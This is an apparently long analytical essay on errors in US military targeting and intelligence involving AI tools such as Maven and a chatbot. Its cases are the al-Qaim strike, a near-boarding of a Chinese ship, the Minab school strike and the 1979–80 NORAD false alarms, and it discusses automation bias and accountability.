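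Airwars describes the two replies of 2026 as apparently contradictory. Both could be true, but the first would then be very weak evidence that analysts did not use Maven. If the files have no place to record the use of AI, an investigator will find no indication of it whether or not analysts used Maven. The lack of a record would be informative only if analysts normally noted their use of Maven.

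The spokesperson added that investigators had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in their estimate of the likely harm to civilians nearby. That finding doesn't show whether AI was involved either, because analysts can follow the vetting procedure without recording whether a colleague or a computer first proposed the target. Without knowing what the software recommended, nobody can examine whether the analysts trusted it too much.

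Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the reply implied the military was keeping no record of its targeting assessments and could not trace where the intelligence behind a strike came from. That is a natural reading, but the spokesperson may not have had access to classified target files, or Central Command may have been unable to match Moore's remarks to particular strikes because she had spoken about the night as a whole. Whatever the reason, the command could not give a clear answer 25 months after the strike.

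Even proof that Maven had found the target would not show that it had made a mistake. The missile may have hit what the analysts intended while al-Rawi was standing too close. US forces also claimed that a secondary explosion had caused some of the damage in the area. A wrong label from Maven would explain a strike on the wrong car, but not a failure to notice a passer-by or to predict the size of a blast.

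Local accounts also conflicted about whether al-Rawi was a civilian. One source listed him among the dead of a militia brigade, but most sources, including people who spoke to Airwars directly, described him as a civilian. The US military accepted that he was a civilian.

### Why the assessment did not cover the technology

The military examined al-Rawi's death through a civilian-harm assessment, a process described in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025). Staff first establish when and where an incident happened, whether it may have hurt anyone or damaged anything, and whether US forces may have been responsible. They then compare the reported incident with records of US operations in the area. If they find a match, the command can order a full assessment to determine whether US operations more likely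 than not caused the harm.

Once the command concludes that its strike killed a civilian, it can count the death, write to the family and consider a payment. None of these steps depends on how analysts found the target. An assessment can therefore be complete for the purpose of counting casualties without mentioning software.

The sources staff used to assess the al-Qaim strike suited the same narrow question. Airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike in good weather, and staff had intelligence reports, imagery, public reporting and information from the Iraqi foreign ministry. The unit involved did not interview witnesses or visit the site. Video of an explosion can show that a man died, but not what was on an analyst's screen when someone chose the target.

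The Pentagon's rules would have allowed a wider inquiry. An instruction issued in December 2023, six weeks before the strike, lists identifying and documenting the causes of civilian harm as one of six purposes of these assessments. It also directs commands to archive accurate data about their operations as far as practicable, and it allows a separate investigation into questions that an assessment does not cover, so a commander could have asked about Maven. But the instruction's use of "cause" is loose enough that an assessor can meet the requirement by writing that an American airstrike killed the man.

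The spokesperson referred to "a comprehensive internal investigation", but it is unclear whether this meant the assessment or something more. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of earlier US assessments and reports that they did not explore the technology used to select targets. The omission at al-Qaim therefore followed normal practice, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. It also means that the same question probably could not be answered for many other strikes. Leaving out the technology made more sense when analysts found nearly every target themselves.

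The annual report listed a payment to al-Rawi's family as under consideration. His brother told Airwars that the family had received nothing from the US military beyond the two-line letter.

### The report about a Chinese ship

The second case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article is based on accounts from four anonymous people familiar with the episode, which took place that spring during the war with Iran.

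A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which follows CNN closely, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals), then misidentified the material on board. The analyst concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

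The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. As Ynet points out in its summary, military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. They treated this one as reliable too, and began planning to intercept the ship.

All four sources described the move towards an interception. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* specifies that two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had got the cargo wrong, so they called off the boarding.

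CNN quoted a source who called the report "entirely false", and a remark that it "almost started a war". Someone with the manifest could check whether the report was false, but the claim about a war is a guess about what China would have done. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that there is not enough public evidence to judge that guess. A boarding might have ended with an angry protest and the release of the ship, or with shooting between the forces of two nuclear powers. The officials who stopped it therefore prevented a serious risk.

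### What CNN could not establish

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official played down the difference, telling CNN that the government's tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The difference still matters for secrecy, because an analyst who typed signals intelligence into a public chatbot would have leaked it.

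It is also unclear how the signals intelligence reached the chatbot. In The Indian Express's summary, the analyst entered it along with details from the manifest, and so had the evidence available to read. Other summaries describe the chatbot as drawing together material held by the government, in which case the analyst may have seen only the chatbot's conclusion.

TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. Nor has anyone explained what made officials take a second look. If it was a routine review done just before any boarding, the same review would probably catch the next false report, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the next one might get through.

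The whole account comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation. Four sources make it unlikely that somebody invented the episode. But they may all have heard the same internal version, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the details than for the main event.

### Who over-trusted what

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the ship report an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description probably fits the analyst. A claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components was serious enough to justify reading the relevant line of the manifest and asking a specialist what the material was. If the analyst passed on the chatbot's answer without doing either, that was a commission error. The case for automation bias is weaker if the analyst did check and the cargo description was ambiguous enough to mislead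 a careful reader.

The label "automation bias" does not fit the officers who planned the boarding, because they didn't know a machine was involved and thought they were relying on a colleague's work. Their trust in the report may even have been reasonable, since the chatbot's answer appeared in the same format as earlier reports, most of which had presumably come from analysts who had read their sources.

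Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to brief colleagues on the uncertainty. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

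A fused answer can also look better supported than it is. A chatbot might misread the manifest and then interpret an ambiguous intercept in light of that mistake. An officer who reads that public sources and intercepted signals both point to nuclear components may then take a single error for two independent confirmations. The two Patriot batteries near Karbala probably misled their headquarters in a similar way. CNN's account does not establish that the chatbot made this kind of mistake, but a reader of the finished report could not have ruled it out.

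One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Several veteran officials said that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts might be more inclined to trust it. The number of users alone makes further cases likely. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If, to take a hypothetical rate, one prompt in a million put a serious error into an official report, dozens of reports would contain such errors.

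### Before the decision and after it

At al-Qaim, the loss of provenance blocked an inquiry after a man had died. In the case of the ship, it hid a reason for doubt while officers were still deciding what to do. These problems need different remedies. Investigators in Iraq needed a record that lasted for years and that they could match to one missile. A warning on an analyst's screen in 2024 would not have helped them if it disappeared after the strike. The officers planning the boarding needed a few words that they would notice while reading in a hurry, since even a complete archive would not have helped if nobody opened it before the aircraft took off.

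Officials traced the false cargo report to the chatbot before the boarding could begin, presumably because the analyst and the original intelligence were still available. More than two years after the al-Qaim strike, Central Command had not established whether AI had any part in it. An error is much easier to trace while the people involved remember what they did, which is a reason to ask about software at the start of an inquiry rather than wait for journalists to raise it.

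The US military has acknowledged al-Rawi's death in writing, but nobody has shown that AI contributed to it. In the ship case, CNN's sources agree that AI produced the error, but no public document confirms that the episode took place. Neither case is good evidence of how often military AI goes wrong.

### Would a label have helped?

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and took over much of Maven from the Pentagon, already had a partial remedy. Airwars reports that in 2025 the NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Whitworth, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. "We want to use it for everything, not just targeting," he said.

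He spoke more than a year after the al-Qaim strike. Even if the label had existed in February 2024, it might not have covered a box that Maven drew around a car in a video, since an analyst could regard the box as a lead rather than a finished intelligence product. The label would also have helped investigators only if someone had copied it into the target file and kept the file.

The ship report appeared after the NGA had introduced its label, but the analyst worked for a different part of the military. Officials told CNN that agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying the tools' output. The analyst may therefore have had no duty to mention the chatbot. A label on the report would have given the officers planning the boarding a reason to examine the evidence before aircraft took off. They learned about the chatbot only after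 they had decided to examine the evidence.

It is less certain whether they would have acted on a label. The on-screen reminder in Skitka's simulator did not help, but it appeared with every instruction. A rare label on an alarming report might attract more attention.

The label would not stay rare if the agency used AI for everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office issues 1,000 reports, and that 5% of those made with AI are wrong, compared with 1% of the others. The office has time to check 100 reports, and a check always finds the error. If 100 reports carry the label, checking those finds five errors on average, compared with 1.4 for 100 reports picked at random. If 900 carry the label, checking 100 of them still finds five errors on average, but checking 100 reports picked at random now finds 4.6. The label is as accurate as before, but it barely helps the office decide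 what to check.

In the ship case, the analyst used AI first to interpret the evidence and then to format the report, and a general label would also have failed to distinguish these uses. An officer who saw only "produced with AI" might have assumed that a person had identified the cargo and a chatbot had edited the prose. Officers who distrust AI might dismiss a sound report because a chatbot had corrected its grammar, which would be a form of algorithm aversion.

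A more useful label would specify which claim came from the machine. For example, the analyst could have stated in the first line of the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo from its description in the manifest, and that no specialist had confirmed this. The officers would then have known which fact to check and whom to call. But the analyst would have to write that line honestly. Software can attach a label automatically, but the label is lost if the analyst copies the answer into another document.

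### Official responses since September

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment either, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

The main response came from Congress. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter from Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels. They asked the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, unrestricted access to investigate. The letter covers the ship report and a strike on the Iranian town of Minab. The senators also asked whether AI-enabled targeting has had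 other serious failures that the public does not know about.

The senators also wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains errors generated by AI. No agency could guarantee this, just as none could guarantee reports free of human error. A more realistic rule would require that, before a report goes out, a named person check every important claim from a chatbot against the original source, which in the ship case was the manifest.

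The Pentagon and the inspectors general do not appear to have replied publicly, and the Chinese government does not seem to have commented officially. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts instead. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, called for arrangements between the two countries to stop technical failures from growing into security crises. He said this would not require either side to share its algorithms or military models.

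An inspector general could fill several of the gaps in CNN's account by reading the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, if anyone kept it. The senators' letter does not list al-Qaim among the incidents to investigate.

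## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, and the senators who wrote about the Chinese ship also asked for an investigation of it.

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on videos, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 a.m. When the school's staff heard about the bombing, they decided to send the children home and called their parents. Some children were still waiting when the missiles struck. AP could not establish how many weapons hit the school. A later Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that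 destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), put the number at two Tomahawk missiles.

Counts of the dead vary. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies by the end of the day, and thought this was too low. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials who put the toll at 175 or more, while state media settled on 168. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) attributes to state media a figure of 168 children and 14 teachers, but 168 is probably the total number of dead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a toll of 156, including 120 pupils, although the categories in his breakdown add up to 155. Airwars, which spent months identifying victims, estimates that 157 to 168 people died. The firmest minimum is the 157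 victims it has named: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of whom worked at the school.

### A school with a military label

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls were added. Military Times noted that the school had its own website. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school.

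In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the tool was not connected to MIDB, the database from which the military develops targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

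Old satellite imagery is a poor explanation on its own. The Decoder reports that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But Bloomberg's investigation describes a 2018 image that already shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. If both accounts are right, the planners' images may well have shown a school. They could have been less sharp than the 2018 image. If they were not, either nobody examined them closely or the people who did saw what the label had led them to expect.

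The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military. The DIA passed the site to Central Command as a military target, and officers there used the outdated data to set the coordinates. When DIA data is old, officers are supposed to check it against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that they did not yet know why the check had not been made. The DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which may help explain why the entry stayed out of date.

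### Checking 1,000 targets

Pentagon officials wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. Staff loaded the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes.

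Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all review a target before anyone fires at it. At Minab, confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. Extra reviewers give little protection if they all consult the same record. If five reviewers check independently and each has an even chance of catching a wrong label, only about 3% of wrong labels get past all five (0.5^5). But if all five look up the same database entry, the later approvals add almost no protection beyond the first.

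An independent check looks feasible, at least in theory. If comparing a recent satellite image with the record takes half an hour (an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Twenty analysts on twelve-hour shifts could finish in just over two days. Checking only the sites with the oldest records would take less time.

The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Albergotti's sources also described a human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images of the site. The software therefore helps only reviewers who already have doubts,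 and those who reviewed the Minab site apparently had none.

### The missing civilian-harm staff

Specialists in civilian harm might have questioned the target. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, estimating who is likely to be there and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon had built up teams of these specialists after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Hegseth then cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one.

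No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. At half an hour per target, one person would need about six weeks of twelve-hour days to review 1,000 sites, and ten people would need a little over four days. But officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also blamed a decision to leave the specialists out of planning, so even a team of ten might not have seen the target. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have led to questions about the school.

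Wes Bryant told AP that the cuts also stopped his former office's work on updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. He said it was well known during his time at the Pentagon that the lists were out of date. The cuts therefore removed people who were trying to fix an existing problem.

### Rival explanations

Within days, people suspected that AI was involved. The Pentagon had just quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven, and the press had reported that planners used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Senate Democrats had sent a similar letter a few days earlier.

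Accounts of Claude's role in the campaign differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the system that ran the operation, since it was one component of a larger platform. The school was labeled a military site before any of this software was involved, so it could have ended up on the target list without a model misreading an image.

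Over the following months, officials and other sources offered several explanations, nearly all of them anonymously.

| Date (2026) | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | AI may have chosen the school | Critics, and Democrats asking questions |
| 11 March | Outdated DIA data; new technology an unlikely cause | People briefed on the preliminary inquiry |
| 18 March | Human analysts missed or failed to record the changes | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
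| July | Senior officials ignored warnings that the data was old | Three sources who spoke to CNN |
| September | Many small failures, including over-reliance on AI | Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation |
| September | No evidence that the software was at fault | Palantir |

Most of these explanations are compatible. Albergotti's sources described how the wrong label arose and remained in the database. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September agreed that the data was old, and added that some staff had counted on Maven to detect this. So people may have made the original error and also relied too much on software to catch it. The headline "Humans — not AI" goes too far if it means that trust in AI played no part. The September account deserves more weight on this point because its main sources took part in the investigation and spoke six months later.

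Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can examine far more images and public information than people can. That may be true of software that someone has set to look for schools among the targets, but it isn't evidence of what Maven did with the Minab record.

The explanations also suit the people giving them, which is a reason for caution while the full findings remain secret. Officers at Central Command have an interest in blaming the DIA's data, and the DIA has an interest in blaming officers for not checking it. Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, told reporters that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also blamed two decades of counterterrorism, during which targeting declined as a career. Lawfare also attributes the problem to the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not that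 process included AI.

### The alert that some staff expected

Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials in Bloomberg's investigation. If they did, and left the record unchecked because no alert appeared, they made an omission error. The aid in Skitka's flight simulator announced most events, so students had some reason to wait for it. Palantir maintains that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If Maven had no function for spotting outdated records, the error was unusual, because staff were waiting for a warning that the system could not give.

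The investigators did not explain why staff had this expectation. Maven combines so much data that a user could easily assume it would detect a contradiction. An officer choosing targets is also unlikely to have read Palantir's contracts. Two people familiar with them told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

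The strike also fits the definition of a commission error, since Maven recommended the site and people approved it. The label is less helpful here because the recommendation was based on an incorrect human-made record, and officers given the same record on paper might have approved the site too. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and an American airstrike on it killed three people. To show that Maven made matters worse at Minab, investigators would have to find that staff checked records less often than they would have without it.

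CNN's sources, by contrast, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's summary. Ignoring an alert is the reverse of an omission error. It isn't really algorithm aversion either, because the officials seem to have skipped the check to save time, not because they thought the warning was mistaken. If senior commanders accepted the risk for the whole target list, the case resembles the Israeli army's reported decision to tolerate errors from Lavender.

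Whether this contradicts the September account depends on which software gave the warnings and who saw them. The summaries of CNN's report do not name Maven. If the warnings appeared in another program, one group of officials could have dismissed them before a second group saw nothing wrong with the target in Maven. If Maven itself displayed the warnings, then staff who complained that it had not flagged stale data either never saw the warnings or were mistaken. In that case, it would also be unclear why Palantir said that spotting bad intelligence was not its responsibility.

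AP's source said that target developers did not know the building was a school. This is consistent with CNN's account, because an officer warned that a record is old still would not know what had changed. Officers may also have seen so many of these warnings that they stopped paying attention to them. Target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, and if the data on Iran was as old, the warning could have appeared on hundreds of targets. No public account gives the number of warnings among the 1,000 targets.

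After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. The function shows that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had promised one earlier. It will probably catch some errors that people miss. But it also gives staff a better reason to expect an alert, so they may be even less likely to look for themselves when the software misses a school. Users would need to know how often the function fails.

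### What became known, and when

Officials knew who had fired long before they could explain the error, and no one has yet had to answer for it.

| Date (2026) | Who fired | What failed | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or days after the strike | Some Pentagon staff knew that the US was responsible | Officials realised that the intelligence was old | |
| March | Preliminary findings of US responsibility leaked; President Trump blamed Iran | Investigators traced the coordinates to outdated DIA data | Democrats asked whether a person had verified the target |
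| April to June | Central Command's head linked the strike to a US missile | An independent general's findings reached Central Command; the analyst's 2019 note became public | Senators tried to force release of the report |
| July | Trump still doubted that the US was responsible | CNN reported the ignored warnings | More lawmakers demanded the findings |
| September | UN investigators held the US responsible | Bloomberg described the wider chain of failures | UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime |
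| November | The US had still not directly accepted responsibility | The Pentagon's report remained unpublished | The House blocked an attempt to impeach Hegseth |

Most outsiders concluded from the weapon that the United States carried out the strike. Analysts who examined fragments from the site identified a US Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The United States was the only country in the war using Tomahawks. A video verified by The New York Times also showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school.

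Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that the strike "was done by Iran", whose weapons he called inaccurate. Two days later, when a reporter asked why nobody else in his administration was blaming Iran, he replied that he didn't know enough about it and wrongly suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. By then the military's preliminary inquiry pointed to the United States, and officials who had seen its findings told The New York Times that they were uneasy about contradicting him. Around the start of July, he said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." On 14 July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

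Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official admission on 19 May, when he said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev reports.

Officials also found the basic cause quickly. One of CNN's sources said they "knew within days" how the mistake had happened because it was "obviously old info". Learning why nobody had corrected the record took much longer, and the Pentagon had skipped one of the usual ways of finding out. Staff first assess whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, which they did for Minab within a week. Analysts, usually from the DIA, then normally review all the available intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, summarising a second CNN report, says commanders had not ordered this review by early July.

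CNN's sources gave two reasons. One said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The head of the DIA later lost his job. Both reasons may have played a part. A DIA review would have had limited independence anyway, because the agency had supplied the wrong label.

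The sources also said that Central Command had given only a few officers access to the investigation's interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used what the witnesses said. Similarly, nobody told the Patriot crews of 2003 about the false tracks in Jordan. A command can keep testimony confidential to protect an inquiry and still warn other units that some targets have outdated labels. Public accounts do not make clear whether Central Command gave such a warning.

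### Who answers for it

Those who may bear responsibility include the analysts who maintained the database, the officers who relied on it, the commanders who set the pace and the defence secretary who cut the civilian-harm teams. Which of them bears most responsibility depends on the disputed facts. If no warning reached the officers who approved the target, the case is stronger against the people who ran the databases and the review process. If senior commanders saw warnings and overrode them, they knowingly endangered whatever was at those coordinates.

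The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, took the harsher view in September. It concluded that the US failure to update its databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission found US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The mission interviewed 73 people for its report on Iran as a whole and used satellite images, videos and expert advice. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It therefore had to judge what American officers knew without the US government's help, so their awareness of the risk is the hardest part of the finding to verify.

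The mission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". It cannot bring criminal cases, though courts can use its findings. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

In Congress, the Republican representative Thomas Massie tried to hold Hegseth personally responsible. One of his eight articles of impeachment alleged that Hegseth had caused the deaths at the school by dismantling safeguards against civilian harm, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* The cuts are well documented, but the causal claim is weaker, because even the Pentagon's investigators were unsure that a civilian-harm review would have saved the school. Hegseth called the articles partisan policy disagreements. On 10 November the House voted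 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Most of the resolution concerned other matters, including the legality of the war, so the vote does not show whether the House held Hegseth responsible for the deaths at Minab.

### The unpublished report

A general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's investigation and submitted findings in April. An official told CNN that the report had been delayed since then because mistakes going back years needed further investigation. By September, other officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth had said in the summer that the Pentagon would release it "when the appropriate time is right".

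In mid-October, Bloomberg learned that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff of plans to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that officials had not made a final decision about the date. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections on 3 November. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report. Adam Smith, who is likely to lead the House Armed Services Committee from January, has promised oversight of the war, according to The Korea Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). His committee could then demand the report itself.

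Lawmakers had already tried to force the release of the Pentagon's investigation through the annual defence policy bill. The Senate's draft would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon hands it over (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The provision also covers information about American strikes on boats (Stassis, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, 2026). The House version, which Representative Sara Jacobs introduced, would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House committee within 30 days of completing it.

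The House wording is weak because the 30 days begin only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon can keep describing it as unfinished. Even a report delivered on time would go to a committee, which might not be able to publish classified parts. The Senate's approach puts pressure on Hegseth from the start, although the Pentagon may accept losing the travel money if it expects embarrassing findings.

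Neither provision is law. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain in mid-November, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that Congress was still arguing about it in early December, when Hegseth urged lawmakers to pass the defence budget. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, supporters will have to reintroduce the provisions.

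The public waited more than nine months for each of the Patriot findings. But the RAF board had to work out why a dead crew's transponder had failed, whereas officials in this case reportedly recognised within days that the intelligence was old. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike in less than a month. It could have done the same for Minab while investigators continued to look into the databases, the warnings and Maven.

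The Army has already briefed families on another inquiry from the same war. On 1 March, a day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. By mid-November, officers had gone over the findings with at least three of the soldiers' families, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. That report is not public either, and some relatives were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. The Minab inquiry is harder because it involves several agencies and years of intelligence records, but that does not explain a plan to wait for an election.

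## Telling an accident from an attack

Fragments of a Tomahawk showed which country had hit the school in Minab, but not whether it had meant to hit a school. Iran and the United States were already at war that morning, but when two countries are at peace, a government that mistakes an accident for an attack could start a war. The US military faced this danger in 1979 and 1980, when its computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks.

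### Test data on the live screens

The warnings came from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft approaching North America. Satellites scanned for the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. Two served the Pentagon, and the third belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

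On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into NORAD's live missile warning system. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described the fault in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's duty officers could not immediately tell that the display was false. This is unsurprising, since the test's writers meant it to resemble a real attack.

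Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display contradicted the sensors. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were tracking none and the satellites had detected no launches. In under six minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack. The alarm still sent ten fighters into the air, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without the president. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, although PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the crews controlling Minuteman nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning.

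The best-known account of that night comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later Defense Secretary, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard this second-hand and may have combined two events. According to the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon had also woken Odom on 3 October that year, over a single missile that a radar had wrongly reported off Oregon.

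NORAD had been testing software on the live computers because its request for a separate test computer had failed for lack of money. After the false alarm, it got a separate $16 million test facility. Engineers never managed to reproduce exactly how the test data had got into the live system. Four months later, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

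### The 46-cent chip

The 1980 warnings, by contrast, came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, which was in the device that prepared these messages, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

SAC's screen first showed the error on 28 May, when 2,020 missiles appeared for six seconds. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, it showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, whose screens were clear because they received the data by another route. The SAC controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, since a real attack could have destroyed the aircraft on the ground. The alert ended after about half an hour, and no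 bomber took off.

Officers at all the command posts soon decided that the data was wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, lists three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

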